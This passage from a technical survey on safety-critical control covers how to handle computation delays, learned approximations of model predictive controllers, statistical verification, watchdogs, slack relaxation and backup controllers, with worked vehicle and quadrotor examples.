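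For the vehicle with a delay of one period, the predicted distance is h − Tv, where v is its current speed. If T = 0.25 s and the vehicle starts from rest at 0.4 m, the controller computes 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 m/s, and the distances are 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 m. These are the distances without a delay, shifted by one period. The condition returns to αT ≤ 1, so prediction removes the effect of the computing delay and leaves only the sampling effect. Prediction can't change the actions already sent, so these must already be safe.

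In *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026) tested prediction on a simulated car with an actuation delay of 1.2 s. The car started at 20 m/s, 105 m behind another moving at 14 m/s. A filter that ignored the delay violated both the distance constraint and the acceleration limit. With prediction, both constraints held, and the car's acceleration was a delayed copy of its acceleration in the delay-free case.

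When the controller assumed a delay of only 0.6 s, the car broke the distance constraint again. Similarly, if the vehicle's true delay is two periods of 0.25 s and the controller predicts only one period ahead, the vehicle ends up 11 cm inside the wall. Kiss and colleagues restored safety in their simulation with a margin that grows near the boundary of the safe set. They also prove that if the prediction error exceeds what the margin covers, the system stays in an enlarged set whose size depends on the error. But two constraints that have a common solution without the margin may have none with it, so the designer has to check the combination. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) addresses linear systems whose delay the designer doesn't know.

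Prediction and margins work well together because the margin then only has to cover the prediction error instead of the whole movement. For the delay caused by computing, the controller can make the prediction easier by applying every action at a fixed time after the measurement, as Ogri and colleagues do. The action then happens no sooner when the solver finishes early, but the controller can predict ahead by exactly the right amount of time.

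## Replacing the solver with a learned approximation

Truncation, missed deadlines and much of the delay arise because a solver needs time to search for its answer. An amortized solver is a neural network that avoids this search by doing most of the computation once, during training. It then performs the same multiplications and additions for every input, so its running time is short and nearly constant. However, its output can violate the constraints, and running it for longer doesn't improve the answer.

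### Training on solutions or on the cost

Engineers usually train the network by imitation, running an ordinary solver on many sampled states and training the network to reproduce its solutions. *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues, 2018) used 1.6 million solutions for a chemical reactor with two state variables. *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks* (Hose, Köhler and colleagues, 2023) used 9.6 million for a quadcopter with ten state variables, and computing them took about 4,100 core-hours. Arranged in a grid, 9.6 million states would cover only about five values of each variable.

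Imitation works badly where the solver returns conflicting solutions for similar states. If a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, the solver may return a path to the left from one state and to the right from a neighbouring one. A network trained to minimize squared error learns the average and steers at the obstacle. *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation* (De Baecke, Acerbo and colleagues, 2026) reduces this effect by giving more weight to solutions that reach the target sooner than solutions from nearby states do. A QP safety filter doesn't have this problem because its solution is unique.

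The alternative is to train on the problem's own cost. The network outputs a plan, the computer simulates it with the model, and the training loss is the plan's cost plus penalties for violated constraints. *Learning Soft Constrained MPC Value Functions* describes 2022 work of this kind by Drgoňa and colleagues. In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations*, Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2026) trained such networks for four simulated machines in 0.2 to 1.7 hours each on one graphics processor. They needed a solver only to discard starting states without a feasible plan. Their network brought a robot arm to its target in 91% of runs without any safety check, whereas the same architecture trained by imitation never did. The solver's plans that it imitated all started with the arm at rest, so it had no examples of planning from a moving state.

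Both methods minimize an average over the training samples, but a small average error does not bound the worst violation. Suppose a network reproduces the vehicle's filter exactly except in the last centimetre before the wall, where it returns 0.5 m/s. Over test samples spread evenly across 5 m, its average error is only 0.001 m/s, because one sample in 500 lies in that centimetre. If a solver's violation never exceeded 0.001 m/s, the vehicle would go at most 0.5 mm too far. With the network, every run reaches the centimetre where the output is wrong. A vehicle that starts 0.2 m from the wall is 9.4 mm away after 29 periods and 1.6 cm inside the wall one period later.

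### Designing the controller to tolerate the error

Hertneck and colleagues start with an MPC that stays safe even if its action is wrong by up to a chosen amount η. They then train a network to imitate this controller to within η. For the vehicle, the network would learn the stricter limit v ≤ 2h − η. If the network's speed is always within η = 0.01 m/s of the exact solution, it never exceeds 2h, and the vehicle gives up at most 1 cm of space.

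In the reactor controller, an error in the first action changes every later state in the plan, so the constraints tighten from step to step. At step k, Hertneck and colleagues shrink the limits by the fraction

ε_k = ε(1 − √ρᵏ)/(1 − √ρ),

where ε is the tightening after one step. The number ρ is below one and describes how quickly a stabilizing feedback brings two neighbouring paths together. Because of this feedback, the tightening levels off on long plans. In the reactor example, η is about a quarter of one percent of the range of the coolant flow. With ε = 0.0022, ρ = 0.9913 and a 180-step plan, the formula still makes the last limits 27% tighter than the real ones. Tolerating even a small network error can therefore take up a lot of the permitted region. An earlier design would have been far worse, since it would have tolerated an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹ here.

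It is hard to prove that a trained network meets the bound at every state, so Hertneck and colleagues test it statistically. They draw starting states independently at random and simulate the reactor under the network from each one until it reaches the terminal set. A run passes if the network stays within η of the exact controller at every state in the run. The test counts whole runs rather than individual states because it requires independent samples, and states within a run depend on each other.

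Hoeffding's inequality then limits the difference between the observed and the true pass rate. After p runs, the probability that they differ by ε_h or more is at most 2·exp(−2p·ε_h²). For ε_h = 0.01 and 99% confidence, this gives

p = ln(200)/(2 × 0.01²) ≈ 26,500.

An engineer who only needs to know that the failure rate is at most 0.01 above the observed rate can drop the factor of 2. The count is then ln(100)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 23,000. Neither count depends on the size of the network or the number of state variables.

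The reactor network passed in 99.87% of 34,980 runs, so about 45 failed. The inequality allows an error of 0.0087 for this number of runs, so Hertneck and colleagues conclude with 99% confidence that the controller is stable and satisfies the constraints from at least 99% of starting states. The network took 3 ms, compared with 0.71 s for the solver, but sampling, training and testing took about 500 hours.

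A failure rate of 1% is high for a safety guarantee, since a machine that starts 20 times a day could lose its guarantee once every five days. The true rate is probably lower, because a run that exceeds η isn't necessarily unsafe and Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound when failures are rare. An exact binomial calculation with 45 failures gives an upper limit of about 0.2% at the same confidence. However, the published procedure adds runs and repeats the test until the network passes, which gives a bad network more chances to pass. The 99% confidence applies only to a single test with the number of runs fixed beforehand.

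*Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues, 2025) bounds the error without random testing. The method limits how fast the network's output can change with the state and uses this limit to decide where to place the training samples. Suppose the speed chosen by the vehicle's network changes by at most 3 m/s per metre, and the speed chosen by the exact filter by at most 2 m/s per metre. The error then changes by at most 5 m/s per metre. With samples every millimetre, every state is within half a millimetre of a sample, so the error there is at most 0.0025 m/s larger than at that sample. This bound holds for every state in the sampled range, but a fine grid becomes impractical with many state variables.

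Nubert, Köhler and colleagues (2020), in *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator*, applied robust MPC with a neural network to a robot arm. Hose and colleagues object that a small error bound across all states can be hard to achieve for large systems. Their quadcopter network produced a feasible plan from only 72% of random test states.

### Building the constraints into the network

For the vehicle, the last layer of the network could compute v = 2h·s(z), where z is the output of the earlier layers and s is a sigmoid. The speed then lies between zero and the limit for any z. Designing such a layer is harder with several inputs and constraints, because an action that satisfies one constraint may violate another.

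Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, handle any set of constraints A(x)u ≤ b(x), whose rows contain the barrier conditions and the actuator limits. If the network's proposal f satisfies them all, the controller applies it. Otherwise, the final layer picks groups of rows γ, treats each group as equations, and computes the candidate

u = f − A_γ⁺(A_γ f − b_γ) + (I − A_γ⁺A_γ)w,

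where A_γ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A_γ. The second term moves the proposal onto the chosen constraints. The third slides it along them in a direction w, which another part of the network outputs. The layer discards every candidate that violates any constraint and returns the remaining one closest to f.

If every actuator has an upper and a lower limit, the permitted region has corners, where as many independent constraints hold with equality as there are inputs. The layer tries every group of that many constraints, so its candidates include all the corners, and at least one candidate is safe. It also tries each constraint alone. In total, it has almost as many candidates as the explicit filter of Mestres and colleagues has active sets, so it is just as impractical for a problem the size of their quadrotor example.

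The guarantee requires the following:

- Every constraint is linear in the action.
- The coefficients in A and b change continuously with the state.
- At every state, at least one action satisfies all the constraints together.
- The designer already has a valid CBF that takes the actuator limits into account.

The third condition is the feasibility requirement of an ordinary QP filter. A safe-by-design network does not need a solver, but its permitted region can still be empty.

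Zhao and colleagues compared the controllers on a simulated point robot among three obstacles. A plain network with a penalty for violations completed the test set in 0.44 s, but it violated constraints, and its largest violation averaged 5.59 over five training runs. The safe-by-design network had no violations but took 11.3 s, so most of its time went into enforcing the constraints. This was only 15 to 22% less time than the various QP filters, which took 13.3 to 14.5 s. The gain in performance was larger, with an objective value of 226 compared with 379 for the best QP filter (lower is better), because training also adjusted the barrier gain α.

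A learned gain needs an upper limit if the controller holds each action for a whole period. At α = 25 per second and a period of 50 ms, the vehicle's distance would go from h to −0.25h in one step. Zhao and colleagues prove safety in continuous time, where this can't happen. Their controller's action can jump when two candidates are equally close to the proposal, so the invariance theorem for Lipschitz controllers doesn't apply. They prove invariance separately, using a definition of motion that allows jumps.

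### Checking a plan before using it

Hose and colleagues accept that the network will sometimes be wrong and check each of its plans before use. The controller stores a feasible plan from the previous period and does the following in each new one:

1. It measures the state, and the network outputs a complete plan.
2. It runs the plan through the model and checks every action, every state and whether the plan ends in the terminal set.
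3. If the new plan passes and costs no more than the stored one, the controller selects it. Otherwise it selects the stored plan.
4. It applies the first action of the selected plan and stores the shifted plan for the next period.

With an exact model, the shifted plan is always feasible, so safety doesn't depend on the quality of the network. However, the controller needs a feasible initial plan. If the machine starts in a steady state, that plan can be to stay there.

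The check has to cover the whole plan because an action can satisfy the present constraint and still leave no safe action later. Suppose a vehicle can slow down by at most 0.1 m/s per period. It is travelling at 1 m/s, 0.25 m from a wall, and the network outputs a speed of 1 m/s for the next period. That would leave the vehicle 0.2 m from the wall, so a check of only the next position passes. But braking from 1 m/s takes 0.225 m, so the vehicle would then be certain to hit the wall. Even under maximum braking, the one-step check would pass for six more periods before every possible speed failed it. A check that requires the whole plan to be safe and end at standstill rejects the network's action immediately. The stored plan, which brakes at once, stops the vehicle 0.025 m short of the wall.

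A one-step check is enough if it tests the right quantity. *State-Action Control Barrier Functions* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) defines such a test by three properties. Every state in the safe set satisfies the original constraints, some admissible action passes the test at each of those states, and every action that passes keeps the system in the set. For the braking vehicle, the test need only require that the distance left after the period is at least the braking distance from the new speed.

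Checking takes one simulation of the model along the plan. Each iteration of a nonlinear solver needs at least one simulation as well as the work of improving the plan. Hose and colleagues measured the following:

| | Reactor | Quadcopter |
|---|---|---|
| Running the network | 0.001 ms | 0.065 ms |
| Simulating the plan | 0.082 ms | 0.146 ms |
| One solver iteration | 0.7 ms | 2.4 ms |
| Solver run to convergence | 430 ms | 1,592 ms |
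| Periods in which the stored plan was used | 48.8% | 8.2% |
| Safe runs without the check | 99.9% | 84.8% |
| Safe runs with the check | 100% | 100% |

The quadcopter solver took over 7,000 times as long as the network and check together, partly because it started without a previous solution. On the same benchmark, Clement and colleagues measured an average of 21.6 ms for the solver and 0.36 ms for their network with its check. They used a different computer and limited the solver to 200 iterations, but their 60-fold speedup is probably closer to what a team with a well-configured solver would see.

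In one quadcopter run, the unchecked network flew safely for 0.6 s and hit a wall 0.3 s later. With the check, the controller switched to the stored plan for three periods and avoided the wall. Violated state constraints contributed to 72.5% of the quadcopter's rejections. For the reactor, 99.9% of rejected plans failed the cost comparison, and most of them were safe. The comparison ensures that the machine reaches its target, but near the target both plans have a cost near zero, so a tiny difference is enough to reject the new one.

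Clement and colleagues therefore allow the new plan to have a slightly higher cost than the stored one, provided it still meets all the constraints. The increase can be at most 0.01 or 90% of the cost of the step just taken, whichever is smaller. Shifting a plan lowers its cost by at least the cost of that step, so the total still falls by at least a tenth of the step's cost and the machine still converges. This raised the share of accepted plans from 4.4% to 97.1% for the robot arm and from 35.7% to 98.3% for a vehicle driving around obstacles.

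A high acceptance rate doesn't mean that the network is useful. When the first plan came from a converged solver, following that plan and then the terminal controller cost at most 1.6% more than solving the MPC in every period. For the robot arm, the network made the result slightly worse. It helped much more when the first plan was feasible but poor. The excess costs compared with MPC were then:

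| | Stored plan only | With the network |
|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 11.2% | 0.85% |
| Chain of masses | 70.6% | 0.88% |
| Vehicle | 18.0% | 0.10% |
| Robot arm | 71.3% | 5.3% |

Clement and colleagues also use Hoeffding's inequality, but only to bound performance. From 3,000 runs per network, they conclude with 95% confidence that the robot arm accepts at least 94.3% of plans on average. If the arm meets different starting states in use, it may follow the stored plan more often, but the safety proof still applies.

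That proof depends on the model being accurate. In both studies, the simulated machine behaved exactly as the controller predicted. If a disturbance pushes a real machine off its predicted path, the new plan and the stored one can both fail the check. For the quadcopter and the chain of masses, Clement and colleagues also checked the terminal set only on dense samples, so the guarantee for those two machines assumes that the points between the samples would pass too.

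### Whether a safety filter brings the timing problem back

Some neural imitations of MPC end in a safety filter instead of a check. De Baecke and colleagues built one for a pendulum that hangs from the end of a motor-driven horizontal arm. The controller has to swing it upright as quickly as possible. The MPC plans 60 steps, with about 300 unknowns, and the network replaces the whole calculation:

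| | Average time | Largest observed time |
|---|---|---|
| MPC | 114 ms | 733 ms |
| Network on the laptop's main processor | 4.8 ms | 10.6 ms |
| Network on its graphics processor | 0.41 ms | 0.998 ms |

The filter takes the network's output and returns the nearest input that keeps the next state inside a control-invariant set. From any state in such a set, some admissible input keeps the machine in the set. The pendulum has only one input, and its safe values form a range, so the filter clips the network's output to that range. Once the controller has the upper and lower bounds, clipping takes two comparisons and can't miss a deadline. Finding the invariant set is the difficult part, and the designer does it before deployment.

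De Baecke and colleagues give 1 kHz as the network's maximum reliable frequency on the graphics processor. That leaves only 0.002 ms between the slowest observed computation and the deadline. They measured this on a laptop with standard Linux, where the operating system and other programs can delay the network, so the slowest observed time isn't a worst-case bound. On the real pendulum they ran the network at 250 Hz, which left a margin of about 3 ms.

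Clipping each input separately isn't enough if a constraint involves more than one of them. The filter then has to go back to solving a QP or use an alternative that runs in fixed time. Formulas computed in advance, as in the motor drive, give the exact solution but suit only small problems. Running an iterative projection such as Πnet for a fixed number of steps also takes a predictable time, but the result can violate the inequalities. With a learned warm start, the solve time still varies because the solver runs until it meets its convergence test.

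For a nonlinear machine in discrete time, the filter may not even be convex. The usual condition applies a barrier function to the next state, so the action passes through the nonlinear model and often through a neural network that represents the barrier. He and colleagues instead train a function Q(x, u) that judges the state and action together, and they allow only the form

Q(x, u) = q₁(x) + q₂(x)u + uᵀQ₃(x)u,

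with Q₃ positive semidefinite. The networks that compute q₁, q₂ and Q₃ can be as complicated as necessary, because the controller evaluates them before it starts to solve for u. The remaining problem is convex. However, Q itself is now an approximation, so the designer has to tighten the constraints during training and show that the learning error is small enough.

Using a solver in the filter brings back the timing problem, but usually in a milder form. If the network takes 1 ms and the QP that filters its output takes up to 20 ms, as in the two-obstacle example, the controller may miss a 10 ms deadline. But a filter for a single action has far fewer unknowns than a 60-step plan, so the methods that bound a solver's worst-case time are much easier to apply.

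## Choosing what to do when no certified action arrives

Every method described so far can leave the controller without a certified action, meaning one shown to satisfy the constraints that the safety proof relies on. The machine keeps moving, so the controller needs a backup source of actions and must switch to it in time. The choice of backup depends on why the first source failed.

### Four reasons for having no action

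Dao, Nguyen and Le (2026), in *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller Comparisons*, counted how often a simulated quadrotor's controller rejected its solver's result. The MPC planned 25 steps every 20 ms, and a fixed linear feedback law took over after each rejection. The controller rejected 4,793 of 50,000 results. OSQP reported 3,743 of these problems infeasible and reached its iteration limit in 925. In the other 125, OSQP reported success, but the plan failed the controller's own check. Dao and colleagues separately tested late answers, the fourth reason for using the fallback.

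| Trigger | What the controller knows | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late answer | Nothing new about the problem | Use a stored certified action, and keep the late answer only as a starting point |
| Solver failure | The problem may still have a solution | Use a stored certified action, and reset the solver's memory |
| Proven infeasibility | No action meets the constraints as written | Switch to a backup controller, because another attempt can't help |
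| Failed check | The solver's status is unreliable | Discard the result and treat it as a solver failure |

Proven infeasibility is the most serious of these cases in MPC. A valid shifted plan would solve the new problem, so if no solution exists, the shifted plan must also violate a constraint, which a new obstacle or a disturbance may have caused. A late answer is no evidence against the shifted plan.

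The formulation can also cause infeasibility. The quadrotor's MPC limited tilt to 0.45 rad at every step, including the current one. If the measured tilt was already 0.46 rad, the problem had no solution, although the quadrotor could still have levelled out. Applying the limit only to future steps avoids this contradiction, but it would have helped in few cases here, since only 111 of the 50,000 solves started beyond the limit.

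For some filters, the controller can detect infeasibility before it starts the solver. *Structure, Feasibility, and Explicit Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives exact tests for linear systems. If several constraints limit the same combination of inputs, they can all be satisfied at once exactly when the largest lower bound is no greater than the smallest upper bound and the actuators can reach some value in between.

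Suppose another vehicle follows 5 cm behind ours at 0.5 m/s, and the filter has to prevent both collisions with α = 2 per second. The constraint on the rear gap then requires a speed of at least 0.4 m/s. With the wall 0.2 m ahead, the upper limit is also 0.4 m/s, so that is the only feasible speed. After one period, the lower bound is 0.41 m/s and the upper bound is 0.36 m/s. Comparing the two bounds is enough to show that the problem is infeasible, so the whole period is available for the fallback.

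### What the watchdog has to do

A watchdog is a timer that triggers the fallback unless a new certified action arrives in time. It has to run independently of the solver, because a solver that hangs would also stop a timer in the same program loop. In *Beyond the Control Equations*, Chur, Johnsen and colleagues (2026) examined 184 controllers in open-source robot software, 21 of which used MPC. They found only one that set an upper limit on the solver's running time.

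Limiting the solver's time doesn't ensure that the whole control loop finishes on time either. *Quantile-Based Command-Reserve MPC for Current-Command Gimbal Pointing* (2026) reports hardware tests of a motorized pointing mount. No solve failed in 28 trials, and the proposed controller's longest solve took 2.8 ms. But 100 of its 12,588 control loops took longer than the intended 10 ms, and one took 44 ms. Each loop also read sensors, ran a neural network and sent commands over a data bus, so a timer around the solver alone would not have detected any of the overruns.

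The watchdog can use the following sequence:

1. Before the solve, store a certified fallback and the time at which its certificate expires.
2. Start the solver with a cutoff that leaves time for the remaining steps.
3. At the cutoff, check the result and the age of the measurement behind it.
4. Send the new action if it passes, and the stored one otherwise.

For the third step, the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends checking actuator limits, constraint residuals, consistency with the dynamics, and timeliness.

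Suppose that, in the worst case, reading the sensors takes 3 ms, preparing the fallback 4 ms, the check 1 ms and sending the command 2 ms. In a 50 ms period, this leaves 40 ms for the solver. Preparing the fallback after the solver's cutoff would leave the same 40 ms, but any delay in stopping the solver would also delay the fallback.

The certificate must also last long enough. *Riemannian Real-Time Optimization for Robotics* (2026) requires the stored plan to be valid for an explicit interval and the backup computation to finish before that interval ends. Suppose the vehicle can brake at no more than 1 m/s² and is travelling at 0.8 m/s, 0.4 m from the wall. It needs 0.8²/2 = 0.32 m to stop. At this speed it covers the remaining 0.08 m in 0.1 s, so braking must begin within two periods. If the brakes take 30 ms to respond, the watchdog has to act after the first missed answer.

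(The original filter allows 0.8 m/s at this distance, but following its limit of 2h from here would take a deceleration of 1.6 m/s². A filter for this vehicle has to use the stopping distance instead.)

A fallback that handles failed solves may not handle late ones. In the driving simulation of *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026), gentle braking replaced 163 of 28,131 solves (0.58%) because they failed or exceeded a tolerance. The median solve took 28 ms, but 5% took longer than 230 ms, against a budget of 100 ms, so most late answers didn't trigger the braking. The longest solve took 5.74 s. A simulation can wait that long, but a real car at 10 m/s would travel 57 m in that time.

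### Holding, sending zero or using the last iterate

Holding the last action is safe only if the designer has shown how long it stays safe. With instant speed control, the vehicle at 0.2 m holds 0.4 m/s and reaches the wall in 0.5 s, after ten periods without a new answer. The time is the same from any distance at which the filter is active, since the speed there is always 2h.

Dao and colleagues replayed measured computing times in their simulation, with the quadrotor holding its previous command whenever an answer took longer than 20 ms. Three of the four standard MPC configurations lost control with the delays from a desktop computer, and all four lost control with the delays from a Raspberry Pi 5. On the Raspberry Pi, lowering OSQP's iteration limit from 4,000 to 100 eliminated every missed deadline and the resulting failures. A solve that reached the limit failed the acceptance test,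 so the linear feedback law took over on time and gave the quadrotor a command for its current state instead of an outdated one.

Another common choice is to send a zero command. Chur and colleagues show a typical safeguard that sets a robot's speeds to zero once its last command is too old. This is safe if the robot can stop in the space available. For the vehicle with limited brakes, commanding zero speed at 0.8 m/s is safe with 0.4 m left to stop, but not with 0.3 m. Zero motor torque may let the vehicle keep rolling, and zero thrust makes a quadrotor fall about 1.2 m in the first half second.

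The age check can also fail if it uses the wrong timestamp. A program that keeps sending an old solution with new timestamps will pass the check. The timestamp should therefore give the time of the measurement that the controller used to compute the action.

Executing the last iterate is safe if the algorithm keeps every iterate feasible or if the iterate passes an independent check. One of the fallbacks in *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) uses the solver's last result only if such a check finds it feasible. If the iterate fails the check, the controller still has no certified action, so this option always needs a further fallback.

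### Continuing the previous plan

The shifted plan takes future constraints into account, and applying its next action requires no optimization. As the feasibility proof for MPC showed, the plan stays safe if the model is exact and the plan ends in a suitable terminal set. A plan that doesn't end in such a set is safe only until its last step.

Model errors shorten the time for which the controller can safely follow the shifted plan. Suppose the plan leaves a margin of 1 cm, and the vehicle can drift from its predicted position by up to 2 mm per period. The margin then covers five periods. The controller can extend this time by comparing each measurement with the plan, since the actual drift is often smaller than the bound. *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* also tests whether the difference between the current state and the old solution is small enough for a quick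 correction, and uses the shifted plan only if it is.

*Test-Time Constraint-Aware Diffusion Predictive Control* (2026) limits how many consecutive periods the controller may reuse its previous plan while it searches for a new one. When it reaches the limit, the controller applies the first action of the candidate plan with the smallest maximum violation. This is better than choosing a failed plan at random, but the paper calls these choices heuristic and gives no guarantee, so the least-violating plan may still lead to a collision.

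### Relaxing a constraint with slack

A slack variable ξ ≥ 0 lets the action violate a constraint at a cost. For the vehicle with instant speed control at h = 0.2 m, the filter could minimize

½(v − 1)² + ½κξ² subject to v ≤ 0.4 + ξ,

where κ is the penalty weight. The solution has ξ = 0.6/(1 + κ). With κ = 100, the speed is 0.406 m/s, although 0.4 m/s was possible. The vehicle ends up 5 mm inside the wall. *Power System CBFs* (2026) finds the same behaviour in a filter with one active constraint. Any finite κ divides the correction between the action and the slack, and the filter approaches the exact one only as κ grows without bound.

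A linear penalty ρξ avoids this problem if ρ is at least as large as the constraint's multiplier in the original QP. The vehicle's multiplier rises to 1 at the wall, so ρ = 1 keeps the slack at zero. With ρ = 0.5, the filter never commands less than 0.5 m/s, and the vehicle drives through the wall. If the network could propose 5 m/s, ρ would have to be at least 5.

Even a large penalty can't restore the guarantee when the original problem has no solution. Suppose the vehicle can't drive slower than 0.3 m/s, but the CBF limit at h = 0.1 m is 0.2 m/s. The relaxed QP returns 0.3 m/s with a slack of 0.1 m/s, and the solver correctly reports "solved". The vehicle hits the wall a third of a second later. A bound on the slack would limit how far the vehicle goes past the wall, just as a bound on the solver's error would, but here the slack grows as the vehicle moves forward.

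Designers add slack to constraints because a robot with many of them still needs an action when some conflict. *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that relaxing the QP usually gives a reasonable action on real robots, though it "enforces (but does not guarantee) safety". The filters in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, which were tested on real ground and aerial robots, relax the barrier constraint but keep the input limits hard, so the action stays within what the actuators can do.

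*Pose-Parameterized Motion Planning and CBF-QP Self-Collision Filtering for a Long-Reach Drilling Boom* (2026) describes slack as "explicit penalized relaxation rather than silent failure". This description is accurate only if the controller reads the slack. The controller should log the value and switch to the backup controller when the slack exceeds the numerical tolerance. If the machine is already outside the safe set and no better backup exists, the relaxed action may still be the best available.

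### Switching to a backup controller

In a Simplex architecture, a monitor switches between a primary controller, which performs the task, and a simpler backup controller, which protects the machine. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems with Simplex Architecture* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) describes a monitor that predicts the state under the primary controller's action and switches if the prediction is unsafe. The switch must happen while the backup can still recover.

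*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of using a backup controller. All three require a terminal set, as in MPC, and a surrounding region from which the backup can safely bring the machine into that set within a fixed time. For the vehicle, the backup brakes at 1 m/s², and the terminal set contains the states in which the vehicle is stopped in front of the wall.

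Suppose again that the vehicle is travelling at 0.8 m/s, 0.4 m from the wall, and that the network wants to keep this speed:

- A backup CBF uses the smallest safety margin along the predicted backup motion as its barrier. Here the vehicle would stop 0.08 m from the wall. With α = 2 per second, the QP requires it to brake at 0.8 m/s² or more immediately. The filter therefore intervenes early but may brake less hard than the backup.
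- Model predictive shielding checks whether the backup would still work after one more period of the network's action. After 50 ms, the vehicle would be 0.36 m from the wall and need 0.32 m to stop, so the filter accepts the action. It accepts one more and then switches to full braking.
- gatekeeper searches for the longest time for which the network can continue before the backup takes over. It finds 0.1 s, stores this result and counts down. The vehicle moves as it does under model predictive shielding, but the controller knows from the start that it has two periods left.

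gatekeeper can also accept an action that model predictive shielding rejects, because a backup that fails after one period may succeed after many. Kim and colleagues simulated a robot in a hallway with a fast obstacle that filled its whole width. The robot could wait in a side pocket or continue to a safe goal. With the backup CBF or model predictive shielding, it kept retreating to the pocket. gatekeeper let the obstacle pass once, then found a safe way to continue to the goal.

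The second simulation was a car on a highway, where the backup changed lanes. The results are averages over five trials each:

| | Network or planner in control, hallway | Reached goal, hallway | Planner in control, highway | Computing time, hallway / highway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | 28.8% | No | 60.8% | 10.3 / 27.9 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% | 1.3 / 2.6 ms |
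| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% | 10.9 / 3.6 ms |
| gatekeeper, parallel search | 87.5% | Yes | 100% | 1.3 / 3.0 ms |

All the methods reached the goal on the highway. gatekeeper's advantage depends on a long enough search with closely spaced switching times. With a short or coarse search, it behaves almost like model predictive shielding. All three filters also depend on the model, the quality of the backup and, when obstacles move, the prediction of their motion.

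### When the fallback also needs computing time

The updates were 100 ms apart in the hallway and 50 ms apart on the highway, so all the average times fit. Kim and colleagues don't give the slowest times. The backup CBF took more than half the time between highway updates on average, and its QP can run late like any other.

A controller can use its backup when no certified action arrives in time. Model predictive shielding has already checked the switch to the backup at the end of the current period, so it can start the backup then if its next check is late. gatekeeper can continue for its stored time, which averaged 6 s in both simulations. When a backup CBF's QP is late, the controller can apply the backup directly if the machine is still in the region from which it can recover. In each case, computing the backup's actions must take a short, bounded time.

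This is harder if the backup is another optimization. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) plans a "safe abort" that brings the robot to rest when the main controller can no longer continue. Preparing a starting point from the predicted motion can shorten this calculation. The researchers also tried forcing the robot through a fixed future state so they could compute the entire abort plan in advance, but this performed poorly in simulation. They instead run a single solver iteration when the abort begins. This is quick, but the result still needs the same check as any other truncated solution.

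Rabiee and Hoagg (2023), in *Soft-Minimum Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control Subject to Actuation Constraints*, avoid an abrupt switch by blending the two actions. Their filter predicts the motion under the backup controller and combines the safety margins at several points into a smooth approximation of the smallest margin, so one barrier constraint replaces many. The approximation is cautious because it never exceeds the true minimum. With 21 points and a smoothing factor ρ of 50 per metre, it can be up to 6 cm too low.

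A linear program then calculates how easily the actuators can satisfy the barrier constraint. The feasibility margin γ is the smaller of this surplus and the barrier's distance above a chosen threshold. If γ is negative, the controller uses only the backup. If γ is above a chosen value κ, it uses only the QP's action. Between these values, the simplest version applies

(1 − γ/κ) × backup action + (γ/κ) × QP action.

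If the QP's solution is to brake at 0.8 m/s² and γ is half of κ, the vehicle brakes at 0.9 m/s². The blend stays within convex actuator limits because both actions do. Rabiee and Hoagg prove that the action is continuous and that, with a high enough threshold, the system also stays safe between the prediction points. But each update requires a trajectory prediction, a linear program and usually a QP. The gradual transition protects against infeasibility, but a late calculation still requires an immediate switch.

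A fixed backup controller can also be unnecessarily cautious, since the same rule has to bring the machine to the terminal set and keep it there. Safari and Hoagg (2026), in *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control*, let the optimization adjust both the plan that leads to the backup set and the length of the prediction. They prove that this problem always has a solution if a backup set is known. In 100 simulated trials of a ground robot, their QP version had no safety violations and the shortest computing time of the four methods compared. Their method removes infeasibility as a reason to need a fallback, but the controller still needs a response to late answers, numerical failures and failed checks.

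### Returning to normal operation

After a fallback, the controller should return to the solver only when a new solution starts from the measured state and passes the check. If failures are intermittent, it can also require several good solutions in a row. For the vehicle, five would take a quarter of a second. The stored fallback has to remain available during this time because the solver may fail again after the first new solution.

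The controller also needs to store each command after applying the actuator limits, or the next problem may have no solution. In the quadrotor simulation, the MPC limited how much each command could differ from the previous request. After a fallback, this was the linear law's request, even if the rotors couldn't deliver it. The rotors could produce at most 11.92 N in total, and the MPC could change the total by at most 0.5 N per step. If the fallback had requested 13 N, the next problem would have required at least 12.5 N and at most 11.92 N, which is impossible, so the fallback would have continued.

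Dao and colleagues say the carried-over request may have caused the quadrotor's jerky inputs. Their measure of input variation was 363 per second with the MPC and 1.6 with the linear law alone. Most of the variation arose within fallback intervals, not at the switches, so waiting longer before returning to the MPC might not have helped. In 50 new simulated flights, giving the MPC the future path instead of only the current target reduced the share of fallbacks from 5.7% to zero and the variation from 194 to 1.3.

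Repeatedly switching between controllers can make a machine unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. Suppose one controller changes two errors p and q to ½p + 2q and ½q in each period, while the other changes them to ½p and 2p + ½q. Under either controller alone, both errors eventually shrink to zero. If the machine alternates between them every period, the errors grow more than fourfold with each pair of periods. Staying with each controller for longer gives the errors time to shrink.

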